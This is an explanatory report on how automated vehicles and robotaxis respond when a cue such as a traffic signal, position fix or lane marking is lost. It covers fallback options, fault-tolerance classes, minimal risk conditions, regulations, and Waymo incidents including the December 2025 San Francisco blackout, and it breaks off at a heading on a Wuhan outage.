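# How an autonomous system should act when a cue its policy relies on suddenly vanishes

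## What can a system do when a cue it relies on disappears?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses its actions from what it observes, without a person directing each step. Examples include driverless taxis, delivery drones and warehouse robots. The system's *policy* is the rule that maps its observations to its actions, which engineers may write by hand or train from examples. A *cue* is an observation that the choice of action depends on, such as a traffic light, a satellite position fix, a camera image or a standing instruction. Cues can fail when the power goes out, a signal drops or a road crew closes a lane. No single response is right in every case, because stopping is sometimes safest but can also cause harm.

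At a traffic light, a driver's normal policy is to stop on red and go on green if the way is clear. This policy depends on facts that the driver rarely checks: the signal has power, the cross street has a red light while this street has a green one, and drivers on the cross street obey it. A fact that must hold for a policy to give good actions is a *precondition*. If the signal goes dark, the normal policy gives no action. Under the California DMV's *California Driver's Handbook*, the driver then stops as if the intersection had STOP signs in all directions and proceeds cautiously when it is safe. This is a *fallback*, the behaviour a system switches to when it can no longer carry out its task in the normal way.

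A fallback is also a policy with its own cues and preconditions. For example, when a traffic light goes dead and drivers treat the intersection as an all-way stop, they go in order of arrival. Each driver has to see who came first and trust that the others have noticed the light is out.

The designers of an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task, must decide in advance whether it should handle dark traffic signals. The conditions they design it for are its *operational design domain* (ODD). *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) quotes the usual definition from the SAE J3016 standard, and that definition covers weather, geography, time of day and the presence or absence of particular road features. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, designed its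 cars to treat dark signals as four-way stops, so for them a dark signal falls within normal driving. A car without such a rule would be at the edge of its ODD and would have to do something else.

### Three kinds of cue loss

A dark traffic signal is *visibly absent*, which makes its loss the easiest kind to notice. The observation itself changes, because a lamp that should be lit is unlit. The same is true when a radio link returns nothing. To detect the loss, the system only needs a reason to expect the cue, such as a map that records a signal at that intersection. Without one, it can miss even this kind of loss, since a camera that finds no lit lamp may be looking at an intersection that never had a signal.

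A *stale* cue still looks normal. A positioning receiver may go on reporting its last position after it has lost the satellites, and a frozen camera may go on delivering the same sharp image. A system can detect the problem only from the cue's age or from a disagreement with another source. At 30 metres per second, a typical motorway speed, a position two seconds old is 60 metres out. Drivers face a similar problem when a traffic signal sticks. Under Section 42-4-612 of the Colorado Revised Statutes, stop-sign rules apply at a dead signal and also at one that stays on steady red or yellow for several cycles. A stuck red light looks exactly like a working one, so the driver has to wait to see whether it changes.

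The hardest case is a cue with a *changed meaning*. The cue is present and fresh, and the system perceives it accurately, but the old rule for responding to it no longer applies. Lane markings that lead into a closed lane are the standard example. The camera reads the paint correctly, but the closure is marked by the road crew's signs and cones, so checking the paint again won't reveal it. The system has to notice the signs and cones and let them override the markings, even though the markings still look normal.

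Either step can fail. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, describes six events in April 2026 in which its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven more cars drove between cones marking a lane closure in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo attributed the defect to failing to recognise the construction zone, wrongly prioritising the avoidance of other freeway hazards, or both. If priorities contributed, better cone detection alone would not have fully fixed the defect.

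Engineers more often sort these events by cause. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, list nearly 30 reasons why an automated car might have to break off a trip. They separate failures inside the ODD, such as a sensor fault or a lost radio link, from arrivals at the ODD's limits and from events the designers never considered. Poor lane markings fall in the first group and incorrect ones in the second. Sorting by cause helps whoever has to get the car moving again. Sorting by how noticeable the loss is matters earlier, because a fallback starts only when something detects the need for it, and a system with a stale or changed cue carries on by default.

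### The possible responses and what each needs

Once a system has registered the loss, it has five broad options.

| Response | What it needs | How it breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| Continue on memory or another cue | A recent, reliable record or an independent second source | The record ages, or one event disables both sources |
| Continue with reduced speed or scope | Enough remaining perception and control for the smaller task | A slow vehicle is a hazard in fast traffic |
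| Ask a person | A working link, a free person, good data and time to wait | Many vehicles ask at once, or the link is what failed |
| Move to a safer place and stop | A reachable safe place, with steering and perception still working | There is no such place, or moving is riskier than staying |
| Stop at once | Working brakes and surroundings that can tolerate a stationary vehicle | Traffic behind cannot react, or the stopped vehicle blocks others |

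Acting on the memory of a vanished cue is sometimes exactly right. In November 2026 Waymo filed a recall after a collision at an intersection under manual traffic control. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), the car had followed an officer's directions before something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. The instruction still applied while the officer was out of view, and a car that remembered it would have stayed where it was. Memory of a position becomes unreliable sooner. A vehicle that loses its satellite fix can estimate its position from its speed and heading, but the errors build up. A heading error of one degree puts it about 3.5 metres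 to the side after 200 metres, roughly the width of a lane.

Slowing down gives the system more time to find out what has changed. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs 75 metres to stop from 30 metres per second and about 19 metres from half that speed. Slowing also makes sense when the system only suspects a problem. Waymo's remedy in the NHTSA filing includes software that reduces speed when the car detects that it *may* be in a construction zone. An operator can also reduce the scope of operation for a whole fleet at once. Rivers reports that after eleven further closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November 2026, Waymo kept its cars off freeways altogether as an interim remedy.

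Asking a person for help usually means *remote assistance*, in which someone at a distance gives advice or confirmation to a vehicle that still drives itself. According to Kröger and Brettin, that person needs reliable real-time data about the vehicle and its surroundings, a stable and protected radio connection, acceptable delay and enough time. The person must also be available. Waymo reports in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that during San Francisco's December 2025 blackout, a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog that added to congestion.

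The link to a remote operator can also fail while the car depends on it. Brettin and colleagues describe a car that reaches a construction site outside its ODD and calls a remote operator, who guides it through. Partway through the site, the connection degrades and the operator can no longer control the car. Its own driving system, already outside the conditions it was built for, cannot reliably perform a proper stopping manoeuvre either. The car might hit a worker, or brake as hard as it can and cause a rear-end crash. They propose letting such a car drive only where it can come to an adequate stop without the link.

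Moving aside before stopping is usually better than stopping in the lane, especially on a motorway, where traffic is fastest. But a vehicle with a fault may swerve into a faster lane on its way to the shoulder. Kröger and Brettin add that a car that sets off again after standing for some time can confuse nearby drivers.

Stopping at once is the natural last resort because the system has to do so little, but it relies heavily on other people to react safely. In earlier work that Brettin and colleagues summarise, researchers simulated a remotely driven car that loses its connection on an urban road and brakes in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. They varied the braking force and the following driver's reaction time, and concluded that under their assumptions this fallback can be considered unsafe.

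### Fail-safe, fail-degraded and fail-operational

Engineers also classify systems by how much of their function survives a fault, an abnormal condition that can make a component or a whole system fail. In *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021) found that many papers on automated driving used the terms for these classes without defining them, and that others contradicted each other. They classify a system by whether it has a fault, whether it can keep a safe state, whether it still provides its specified function, and whether its performance still reaches the nominal level expected of a fault-free system.

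They combine safety and function in one quantity, the operability *o(f)*, where *f* is a particular combination of faults. It equals 1 if the system is in a safe state and provides its function, 0 if the system is in a safe state but does not provide its function, and −1 otherwise. They write available performance as *p*ₐ*(f)* and nominal performance as *p*ₙₒₘ.

| Regime | Behaviour under the fault combination *f* | Condition |
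|---|---|---|
| Fail-operational | Keeps its function at full performance, safely | *o(f)* = 1 and *p*ₐ*(f)* ≥ *p*ₙₒₘ |
| Fail-degraded | Keeps its function at reduced performance, safely | *o(f)* = 1 and *p*ₐ*(f)* < *p*ₙₒₘ |
| Fail-safe | Gives up its function and goes to a defined condition that keeps it safe | *o(f)* = 0 |
| Fail-unsafe | Cannot keep a safe state | *o(f)* = −1 |

An engine's limp-home mode, which lets a trip continue at lower speed, is fail-degraded. A system that loses performance in steps like this while staying safe shows *graceful degradation*.

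The labels depend on where one draws the boundary of the system. Stolte and colleagues describe an electronic steering system with two motors, one of which develops a fault and stops applying torque. That motor is fail-safe. The steering as a whole is fail-operational if the other motor can supply all the torque the car requires, and fail-degraded if it can supply less than that but still enough to drive safely. The labels also depend on the faults, because a single combination that the designers have not covered is enough to invalidate a label for the whole system, and 20 distinct faults allow more than a million combinations.

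The scheme has a larger gap for cue loss. It assumes that the specification is sufficient and that a fault-free system can always keep a safe state. A car that follows intact lane markings into a closed lane may have no fault, but it still endangers the people working there. The taxonomy fits a dead sensor or a broken link well, but it doesn't cover a cue whose meaning has changed. The paper leaves that extension to future work.

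### Why a minimal risk condition may not be a safe state

When an automated car gives up a trip, it performs a *minimal risk manoeuvre* that should end in a *minimal risk condition*. SAE J3016, as Brettin and colleagues quote it, defines this as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. Stolte and colleagues define a *safe state* as one "in which a system does not pose an unreasonable risk".

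A minimal risk condition is, at best, the least risky stopping place the car can reach, whereas a safe state has a risk below the level that people accept. If the best available place is a live motorway lane just past a bend, the car can choose correctly and still end up somewhere unsafe. A draft of ISO 21448 treated the two terms as equivalent, but the technical report ISO/TR 4804 distinguished them. Stolte and colleagues agree with the report. In their worked example of an automated car, they have to assume a proof that the minimal risk condition is safe, and they note that such a proof would need further research.

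A stopped car can also become less safe as the traffic around it changes. Kröger and Brettin consider a remote operator who must choose between leaving a car in an unacceptable position and moving it at an unacceptable risk. They suggest that limiting the ODD might prevent this dilemma. Perhaps a car should avoid a road where an emergency stop would be dangerous, even if it can drive there well.

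### Two opposite errors

A system that has lost a cue can err by continuing when the rule no longer applies, as Waymo's cars did among the cones, or by stopping when continuing would be safer, like a car that brakes hard for a brief dropout with traffic close behind. Precautions against one error tend to make the other more likely. A car that halts at every cone it is unsure about will rarely enter a work zone, but it will often stop needlessly in a lane with moving traffic.

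Let *p* be the probability that the rule no longer applies, *C* the harm from continuing in that case, and *S* the harm from stopping when the rule still holds. Stopping has the lower expected harm when *pC* > (1 − *p*)*S*, or *p* > *S*/(*S* + *C*). If wrongly continuing is nine times as harmful as wrongly stopping, the car should stop when *p* exceeds 0.1. If the two are equally harmful, the threshold rises to 0.5.

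Both harms vary with the situation. *S* is small in an empty car park and large on a motorway. It also grows when an entire fleet loses the same cue at once, because fifty stationary cars can block fire engines from a district, while a single one is only difficult to get around. Slowing down, or moving aside before stopping, can reduce both harms if the system still has enough time and can perceive its surroundings well enough to do so.

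## What do driving rules require when an automated vehicle cannot continue normally?

Under the rules for automated vehicles, a trigger starts the fallback, and the system asks a human driver to take over if there is one. Otherwise, the car performs a minimal risk manoeuvre and comes to rest in a minimal risk condition. Later it drives on or someone removes it. The rules are fairly precise about the braking but much vaguer about how a car should detect that it has to stop, where it may stop and what happens afterwards.

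They also differ in legal force. J3016, from the engineering association SAE International, is a set of definitions that binds nobody until a law or contract uses it. Standards from ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, are also voluntary. Countries adopt UN Regulations under a 1958 agreement and recognise each other's approvals of vehicles that meet them. A UN Global Technical Regulation (GTR), under a separate 1998 agreement, works less directly. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each member country starts its own process to bring all or part of the text into national law, and gives written notice if it finds it cannot. The European Union has its own regulation for fully automated vehicles.

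### Who has to act at levels 3, 4 and 5

J3016 grades driving automation from level 0 to level 5. At level 3 and above, an automated driving system performs the whole driving task while it is switched on. These levels differ in where the system can drive and in who responds when a trip cannot continue.

| Level | Where the system drives | Who must bring the car to a minimal risk condition |
|---|---|---|
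| 3 | Within its ODD | A human who is ready to take over on request |
| 4 | Within its ODD | The system |
| 5 | Wherever a human driver reasonably could | The system |

An older J3016 definition, which appears in the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019), described the minimal risk condition as any condition to which a user or a system may bring the vehicle to reduce the risk of a crash. That definition did not mention stopping.

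Neither that wording nor the current one specifies how good the stopping place has to be. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar, argued in a 2022 post for Stanford CIS that this omission undermines J3016's levels of automation. The standard lets the minimal risk condition vary with the type of failure, the ODD and the circumstances. If a system can only ever stop in its current lane, stopping there is the best it can do, so that counts as its minimal risk condition, and the system always reaches it. But a system that always reaches a minimal risk condition without human help is level 4 by definition. Level 3 would then cease to exist, although its standard example has long been a car that, when its driver fails to respond, stops without reliably reaching the shoulder.

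Smith proposes splitting the term in two. The *attainable* minimal risk condition is whatever the car can reach given every constraint, including the limits of its driving system. The *expected* minimal risk condition is what the car should reach given the road and the rest of the vehicle, ignoring the driving system's weaknesses. At a minimum, the expected condition requires the car to stop outside the active lanes unless the vehicle or the surroundings prevent it.

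If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, a car that stops in its lane meets this expectation, because no driver could do better. If a collision with a deer destroys critical sensors, the system may be unable to tell whether the way to the shoulder is clear. Stopping in the lane may be the best it can do, but this still falls short of the expectation, because the car could still drive and a shoulder was available. Smith counts this as a failure of the driving system, though not necessarily a blameworthy one.

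By that test, a car that loses a cue and stops in a traffic lane has usually failed, because a car with a frozen camera or a lost position fix can still move and the shoulder is still there. Smith concedes that it is difficult to decide where the driving system ends and the rest of the vehicle begins. A brake actuator could belong to either, especially in a vehicle designed for automation from the start.

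In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith applies this distinction to robotaxis, after Waymo's cars stopped in San Francisco intersections during the blackout of December 2025. If a car awaiting remote assistance keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition, Smith would class it as level 4. If it instead pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not, level 3 is arguably the better label.

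### What starts the manoeuvre

J3016 mentions two triggers, a system failure and an exit from the ODD. A British paper of September 2026 on the new UN rules adds collisions, remote termination and a user who fails to take over, according to a summary from GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle regulation. Kröger and Brettin list 27 triggers, 17 of which arise inside the ODD, including radio dead spots, flash ice, local fog and violent interference by passengers.

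Kröger and Brettin drew the list from outside sources and their own experience, and they do not claim that it is complete. It gives no frequencies, so a manufacturer could not use it to decide which triggers to prioritise. But it does show why a general rule for starting the manoeuvre is hard to write, since a vehicle needs different sensors and a different response for flash ice than for a passenger who grabs the controls.

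The main technical standard for the manoeuvre, ISO 23793-1, *Intelligent transport systems — Minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) for automated driving* (2024), covers the car's performance from the start of the manoeuvre to its end. It explicitly excludes methods for detecting failures and the decision to start the manoeuvre. The stated reason is that many situations can trigger a manoeuvre and the industry has no general agreement on how to classify them.

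A car can therefore satisfy the standard and still drive into a closed lane, because its software never detected a reason to stop. This can happen when a cue is stale or its meaning has changed. Kröger and Brettin traced how particular failures might unfold and found that, in some similar cases, the car would have kept driving in breach of traffic rules or outside its design conditions. This led them to ask whether automated cars need continuous monitoring from outside.

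European law has one narrow rule against stopping for a cue that is lost only briefly. It applies to automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at no more than 30 km/h. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), a car that only appears to have left its operational design domain (ODD), for example because of a temporary position error, may continue as soon as the system confirms that it is still inside. The episode does not count as grounds for a minimal risk condition. If the system recognises damage or misuse, however, the car goes directly to a minimal risk condition.

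This tolerance suits a car park. At 30 km/h a car travels about eight metres in a second, and it can wait for its position estimate to recover with little danger of being hit from behind. At motorway speed it would travel nearly four times as far in the same time.

### Asking the driver first

A level 3 system must ask the driver to take over and give them time to respond. UN Regulation No. 157, which has covered automated lane keeping since 2021, set the earlier rules for this. If the driver does not respond, the system starts a minimum risk manoeuvre no sooner than ten seconds after the request began. It slows the car within its lane, aims to brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared, and switches on the hazard lights. If the system or the vehicle fails severely, the system may start the manoeuvre immediately.

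At 30 metres per second, a car that holds its speed covers 300 metres in those ten seconds and about 113 metres more while it brakes, so it must drive competently for more than 400 metres after requesting help. That is reasonable when the trigger is the end of a permitted stretch of road, which the car can predict from its map, but much less so when the car has lost the cue it steers by. The exception for severe failures helps only if the system recognises the failure as severe.

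The 2026 UN rules distinguish two types of automated driving feature, ADSF-1 and ADSF-2. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a guide from the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, only ADSF-1 features need a *fallback user*, a person who resumes control on request. An ADSF-1 feature must check that this person is ready before it hands over control. If nobody responds, the car must reach a "mitigated risk condition" by itself.

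This requires more of the car than J3016 does at level 3. Smith points out that a level 3 system whose driver does not respond may try to reduce the risk, but nobody expects it to reach a proper minimal risk condition reliably. The braking figure has carried over from the lane-keeping rules. A May 2026 amendment to the draft GTR, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), set in two rows of an annexed table a fallback deceleration of 4 metres per second squared.

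GlobalAutoRegs lists a series of changes to the handover that Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed in autumn 2026. Under these proposals, the system would cancel the handover and fall back if the user is not suitably engaged when the available time runs out. If there is too little time for a handover, the system would go straight to the fallback.

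The same group wants the system to give up control gradually as the user takes hold, and to be able to take it back if the car begins to move unsafely. With a simple request to take over, a driver may touch the wheel within the time limit without yet understanding the traffic, and the system could switch off before the driver can drive safely.

A car without a driver may depend on remote support. A British paper of October 2026 suggests that the drafters consider new requirements for how a car should perform when expected support does not arrive. Such a requirement would matter for the car in section 1 that loses its connection halfway through a construction site.

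### How the car stops

ISO 23793-1 sets minimum requirements for the two simplest manoeuvres. In a *straight stop* (type 1), the car brakes without following the lane. In an *in-lane stop* (type 2), it stays in its lane as it slows. ISO is developing Part 2 for the *road shoulder stop* (type 3). Neither part covers failure detection or the decision to start the manoeuvre.

The types of stop differ greatly on a bend. If a car takes the same 113 metres to brake in a straight line while the road curves gently, with a radius of one kilometre, it ends up more than six metres to the side, which is nearly two lanes. A straight stop therefore suits a straight road, a low speed or a car that can no longer do anything else.

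According to a description of the standard from ISO (2024), ISO 23793-1 gives high-level principles for choosing a type of minimal risk manoeuvre, based on the state of the vehicle and the traffic around it, but does not set an algorithm. It also allows the type to change, which is useful because the cues behind the choice may fail during the manoeuvre. A car heading for the shoulder must detect the lane markings, the traffic beside it and the free space ahead. If it can no longer detect that traffic, an in-lane stop may be its only option.

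The British Standards Institution's *Minimal risk condition* gives two examples of how the right stop depends on the setting. A car on a highway with a minor sensor fault might move to the hard shoulder, brake gently and switch on its hazard lights. A slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward lidar, which measures distance with laser light, might stop immediately. The shuttle has lost its view of the road ahead, and an abrupt stop endangers fewer people at low speed.

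Among these options, the manoeuvres that rely least on the car's perception also tend to leave it in the worst places. A car that has lost many cues on a fast road will therefore often have to stop where a car with one minor fault would not.

### Where the car has to end up

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) applies to fully automated vehicles in predefined areas, on predefined routes and in valet parking. It defines a minimal risk manoeuvre as one that minimises risk by stopping the vehicle "in a safe condition (i.e. minimal risk conditions)". But its definition of a minimal risk condition, like the one in J3016, requires only a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. The regulation therefore assumes that a minimal risk condition is safe, which Stolte and colleagues wanted proven.

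It does define risk as "unreasonable" if the overall level for occupants and other road users is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in a comparable service and situation. An authority could use this to object to a system that often stops in live lanes. But the comparison covers the overall risk of the service, so such a system might still pass if it drives very well the rest of the time.

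On 24 June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations approved two texts on automated driving systems, UN Regulation No. 185 and GTR No. 26. The UN Regulation covers vehicles from quadricycles and cars to buses and lorries, as GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems : Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2026) sets out. Its performance requirements determine when a car must reach a mitigated risk condition. They do not specify how the car gets there or what state it ends in, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*.

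Proposed guidance calls for a full stop with the parking brake on, and possibly hazard lights. Its examples of an end state include stopping in the lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the highway and driving to the nearest parking spot. A car can therefore meet the same rule by stopping in front of a lorry or by parking in a side street. The World Forum is due to consider the guidance for possible adoption in March 2027.

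In April 2026, SAE proposed correcting a passage in the draft guidance that suggested ADSF-2 features could meet a lower standard for the stop. Under the correction, which appears in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), both types of feature must aim to stop in a safe location, in line with traffic rules, after leaving the ODD. In a separate proposal on incident reports, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, SAE noted that the regulation does not define an unsafe stop location. Another proposal, from the end of April, removed an explanation of how the two feature types would fall back, because the working group had not fully explored the differences.

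A May 2026 edit to the draft regulation replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition" in an annexed table, and the GlobalAutoRegs summary gives no reason for the change. Smith considers the same prospective change in J3016 unfortunate. "Mitigated" is arguably the more accurate word, since a car that has stopped in a traffic lane has reduced some risks without reaching the lowest possible one. But it also drops the suggestion that a car should look for the best available place to stop, and the UN text does not make up for that by requiring a particular end state.

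Another requirement may partly fill this gap. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reports that automated driving must match or exceed the performance of a competent human driver. A competent driver in a working car rarely stops in a motorway lane beside an empty shoulder, so an authority could refuse to approve a system that stops there. That decision would rely on a general standard, which another country's authority might interpret differently.

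SAE International's *AVSC Information Report on Automated Driving System-Dedicated Vehicle (ADS-DV) Stopped Conditions* (2025) classifies the ways a driverless vehicle can be at rest. Smith had earlier proposed ranking stopping places, from an active lane through narrow and wide shoulders to a car park or the entrance of a hospital emergency department. A ranking would give "minimal" a definite meaning, because an authority could ask whether the vehicle could have reached a better place.

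UN Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft on 30 July 2026 and gave them six months to object. The regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them do, so it cannot take effect before the end of January 2027, although UN News expected the new rules to take effect in roughly a month. The June vote established the GTR, but countries still have to write it into their own rules. The British paper of September 2026 lists the definition of the mitigated risk condition as an open question.

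### When the car may drive on

Under all the rules, a stopped car should not simply set off again, but the rules differ on who decides when it can move. The provisions below come from the texts of the rules and from Kröger and Brettin, who compared the European, German and Swiss rules with the ISO standard.

| Rule | Condition for moving again |
|---|---|
| EU 2022/1426, general rule | The system's self-checks, an operator, or both confirm that the cause of the stop has gone |
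| EU valet-parking rules of 2026 | The car may leave if a driver switches it to manual mode and drives it |
| ISO 23793-1 | A human always has to interact with the system before it resumes |
| UN Regulation No. 157 | The driver has to move the car, and can reactivate the system only after restarting the vehicle |
| Germany | A remote supervisor approves a manoeuvre that the system proposes, or suggests another if the car asks |
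| Switzerland | If the system cannot move the car, only a driver on site may do so |

As worded, the EU's general rule lets a car clear itself through self-checks, while the ISO standard always requires a person to be involved. The Commission's amendment of March 2026 did not change the general rule and added the valet-parking provisions in a separate annex.

A self-check works well for faults the system can observe, such as when a restarted sensor delivers good data again, but poorly when a cue's meaning has changed. If the system followed lane markings into a road closure and stopped only because it met an obstacle, the self-check may find all sensors working and detect no problem. A remote operator could notice the closure, but Kröger and Brettin point out that the operator's information about a stationary car comes mainly from the car's own driving system and sensors.

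The general rule also depends on the cause of the stop going away. Rain stops and radio links return, but a traffic signal may stay dark all night. If a car's ODD requires working signals and the car has stopped at a dark one, it is not permitted to resume its trip while the signal is out, even if it could easily cross the empty intersection.

After the manoeuvre, the EU regulation lets an on-board operator ask the system to move the car to a nearby preferable location, using its remaining performance and going no faster than 6 km/h. A remote operator may do the same if it is safe. At 6 km/h, 100 metres takes a minute, so the provision can get a car out of an intersection or onto a shoulder but is little help on a long bridge. The driving system still does all the driving, so the provision doesn't work if that system has failed.

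German law gives the remote supervisor a larger role. When the stationary car requests an alternative manoeuvre, the supervisor has to suggest one and carry it out if the system accepts it, with the driving system switched off if necessary. Switzerland requires a driver on site, which avoids the risk of losing a remote connection during the move, but the car has to stay where it is until that person arrives.

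Kröger and Brettin found very little beyond these provisions. The rules give no procedure for cases where the cause of the stop cannot be removed and someone has to take the car off the road. They also do not cover partial failures, such as the loss of a backup power supply in a car that can otherwise drive. The EU regulation leaves instructions for taking over after the stop to the manufacturer's operating manual, so two cars with the same fault on the same road may follow different procedures.

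To see what such procedures would have to cover, Kröger and Brettin built *scenario trees* for five of their reasons for a car to stop. Each tree starts from one cause, such as a failure of the internal power supply, and branches at yes-or-no questions until it reaches an end state. In most cases the car could start the manoeuvre safely and reach a minimal risk condition. But many branches then ended with the car returning temporarily to traffic, sometimes with a partly defective driving system, because staying stopped was riskier.

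The exercise consisted of two brainstorming sessions of at most eight people and put no weights on the branches, so it does not measure how often each outcome would occur. It is still a useful check on the rules. A rule that releases a car only once the cause has gone does not deal well with a defective car that would be safer somewhere else.

According to Kröger and Brettin, the operator who has to make this decision may be watching several vehicles, may have had little to do for hours, and must suddenly understand an unfamiliar situation from incomplete data. They expect errors, and suggest that the driving system could check its own health and plan its own way out of the stop. That would reduce the operator's load, but the analysis behind the suggestion concerns single, privately owned cars. For fleets, Kröger and Brettin also note that a road shoulder may not have room for several vehicles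 that stop at once.

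## What happened when robotaxi fleets lost traffic signals, connections or valid lane information?

Between December 2025 and November 2026, three large robotaxi failures began with a lost cue. In San Francisco, a power cut turned off the traffic signals, and in Wuhan, according to press reports, the cars lost their connection to the operator's servers. In both cities the cars stopped too much. On American freeways, road crews closed lanes that were still marked, and the cars kept going when they should not have.

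### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic signals went dark. Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day by treating them as four-way stops. Problems arose when cars asked remote-assistance workers for confirmation and waited at the intersection for an answer. Waymo had introduced these requests as a precaution when its service was much smaller.

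Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. The first signals failed at about noon, but Waymo saw no notable problems for several hours. At about 3 p.m. it began calling some cars back because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m. the requests rose far above their usual volume and the answers slowed. Waymo suspended passenger service at about 5:55 p.m. and hurried to park its cars or bring them back to the depot.

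The fire department's records show that a road was blocked even earlier. According to SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), the first firefighters reached the substation at 2:20 p.m., found a Waymo car in the way and had to spend time moving it. An ambulance that set out at 5:14 p.m. came upon a disabled Waymo car and arrived 40 minutes late. Soon afterwards, another car blocked a fire unit on its way to a burning building. A dispatcher was still on hold with Waymo 21 minutes after the city first told robotaxi companies to keep away from that fire.

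Waymo, the city's transport agency and SFCTA, the county transportation authority, each counted something different.

| What they counted | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo cars active in the outage area, noon to 11 p.m. | 829 | Waymo |
| Stops of two minutes or more in that area and period | 1,593 | Waymo |
| Cars that someone had to retrieve by hand | At least 63 | SFCTA |
| Separate robotaxi incidents reported to the city, 2 p.m. to midnight | 42, against 6 on the previous Saturday | SFMTA |
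| Calls from emergency dispatchers to Waymo's hotline | 31, lasting 2 hours 36 minutes in total | SFMTA |

Some of the 1,593 stops had nothing to do with dark signals, such as when cars were stuck behind other stationary vehicles. More than 96% of all the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. That is reassuring about the cars' ability to recover, but a two-minute stop and a fifty-minute stop count the same in that figure.

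Reports to the city peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. Suspending service stops new trips but doesn't clear the streets, because empty cars still have to cross intersections without working signals to reach a depot.

### How a backlog of requests stops a fleet

Waymo has not published its request rates, but an invented example shows how delays can grow. Suppose the remote staff can clear 40 requests a minute and 60 arrive. The backlog grows by 20 a minute. After four minutes, 80 cars are waiting, and a car that joins the queue will wait two minutes, long enough to count as a stoppage under California's definition. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and a new one will wait 15 minutes.

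In general, if *a* requests arrive each minute and the staff clear *s*, a car that sends a request after *t* minutes of overload waits (*a* − *s*)*t*/*s* minutes, which is half of *t* in this example. If arrivals then fall to 30 a minute, the queue shrinks by only ten a minute and takes an hour to empty. This slow recovery might help explain why reports to the city peaked after the service had closed.

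The example assumes an unlimited supply of cars. In a real fleet, a waiting car can't reach another dark signal and send another request, so the backlog levels off. Suppose a fleet sends 60 requests a minute when every car is moving. Once a third of the cars are waiting, the others send only 40 a minute and the staff can keep up. The share of cars waiting settles at 1 − *s*/*a*, whatever the size of the fleet, and stays there until the blackout ends.

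The overload also arrives with little warning. At 35 requests a minute, the same staff would cope and nobody on the street would notice a problem. Waymo's several quiet hours on 20 December are what one would expect from a system approaching its limit.

Real queues can be worse than this. Smith suggests that Waymo may have had a poor system for sorting and assigning requests, which could cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone. He also noticed some robotaxis blocking others in images from that night. A car that has received its confirmation still can't move if the car blocking it is waiting for one, so the order in which staff answer matters. That order is hard to get right when each car is treated as an independent case, as Smith thinks the industry tends to do.

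### Waymo's remedy and its critics

Waymo made two changes to the system that failed. A sudden rise in requests about dead signals now triggers an internal alert, so the company can respond sooner. Staff can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars there more context and reduces the number of requests they send. In the invented example, the second change would need to remove only a third of the requests to stop the queue from growing. It therefore targets the problem well, and is probably cheaper than hiring 50% more staff.

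Asking for fewer confirmations is also risky, because the confirmations existed to catch cases where crossing would be wrong, and a blackout produces more such cases. Police officers were directing traffic by hand at some San Francisco intersections that evening, and a car that asks for fewer confirmations depends more on recognising an officer by itself. Eleven months later, Waymo recalled its fleet over its handling of intersections where police direct traffic, after the collision described in section 1. There is no evidence that the blackout changes played a part in that collision.

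The blackout marker is itself a new cue that reaches the car over a network. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut had knocked out cellular networks as well as traffic signals. Waymo blames the delays on the volume of requests and has not blamed lost connections. In a larger disaster, however, lost connections might prevent a car from receiving the marker or requesting help.

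Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure". Waymo's timeline offers some support for this view, since the company suspended service nearly six hours after the first signals went dark and almost an hour after requests surged.

During an earlier emergency, on 8 June 2025, dispatchers called Waymo's hotline five times and spent 38 minutes on the phone without getting an effective response, according to the SFMTA. Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor texted. The SFMTA wants the state to require emergency plans scaled to the size of a company's fleet, and joint exercises to test them. Waymo told the commission that the blackout had raised no safety or reliability issue that its rule-making needed to address.

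At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised for the disruption. The SFCTA reports that Waymo said it had given its hotline dispatchers more training and set up a way to rank urgent problems. But the company declined to give the ratio of remote operators to cars or say when it would have more capacity. Without that information, outsiders can't work out how large a blackout its staff could now handle.

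### The Wuhan outage

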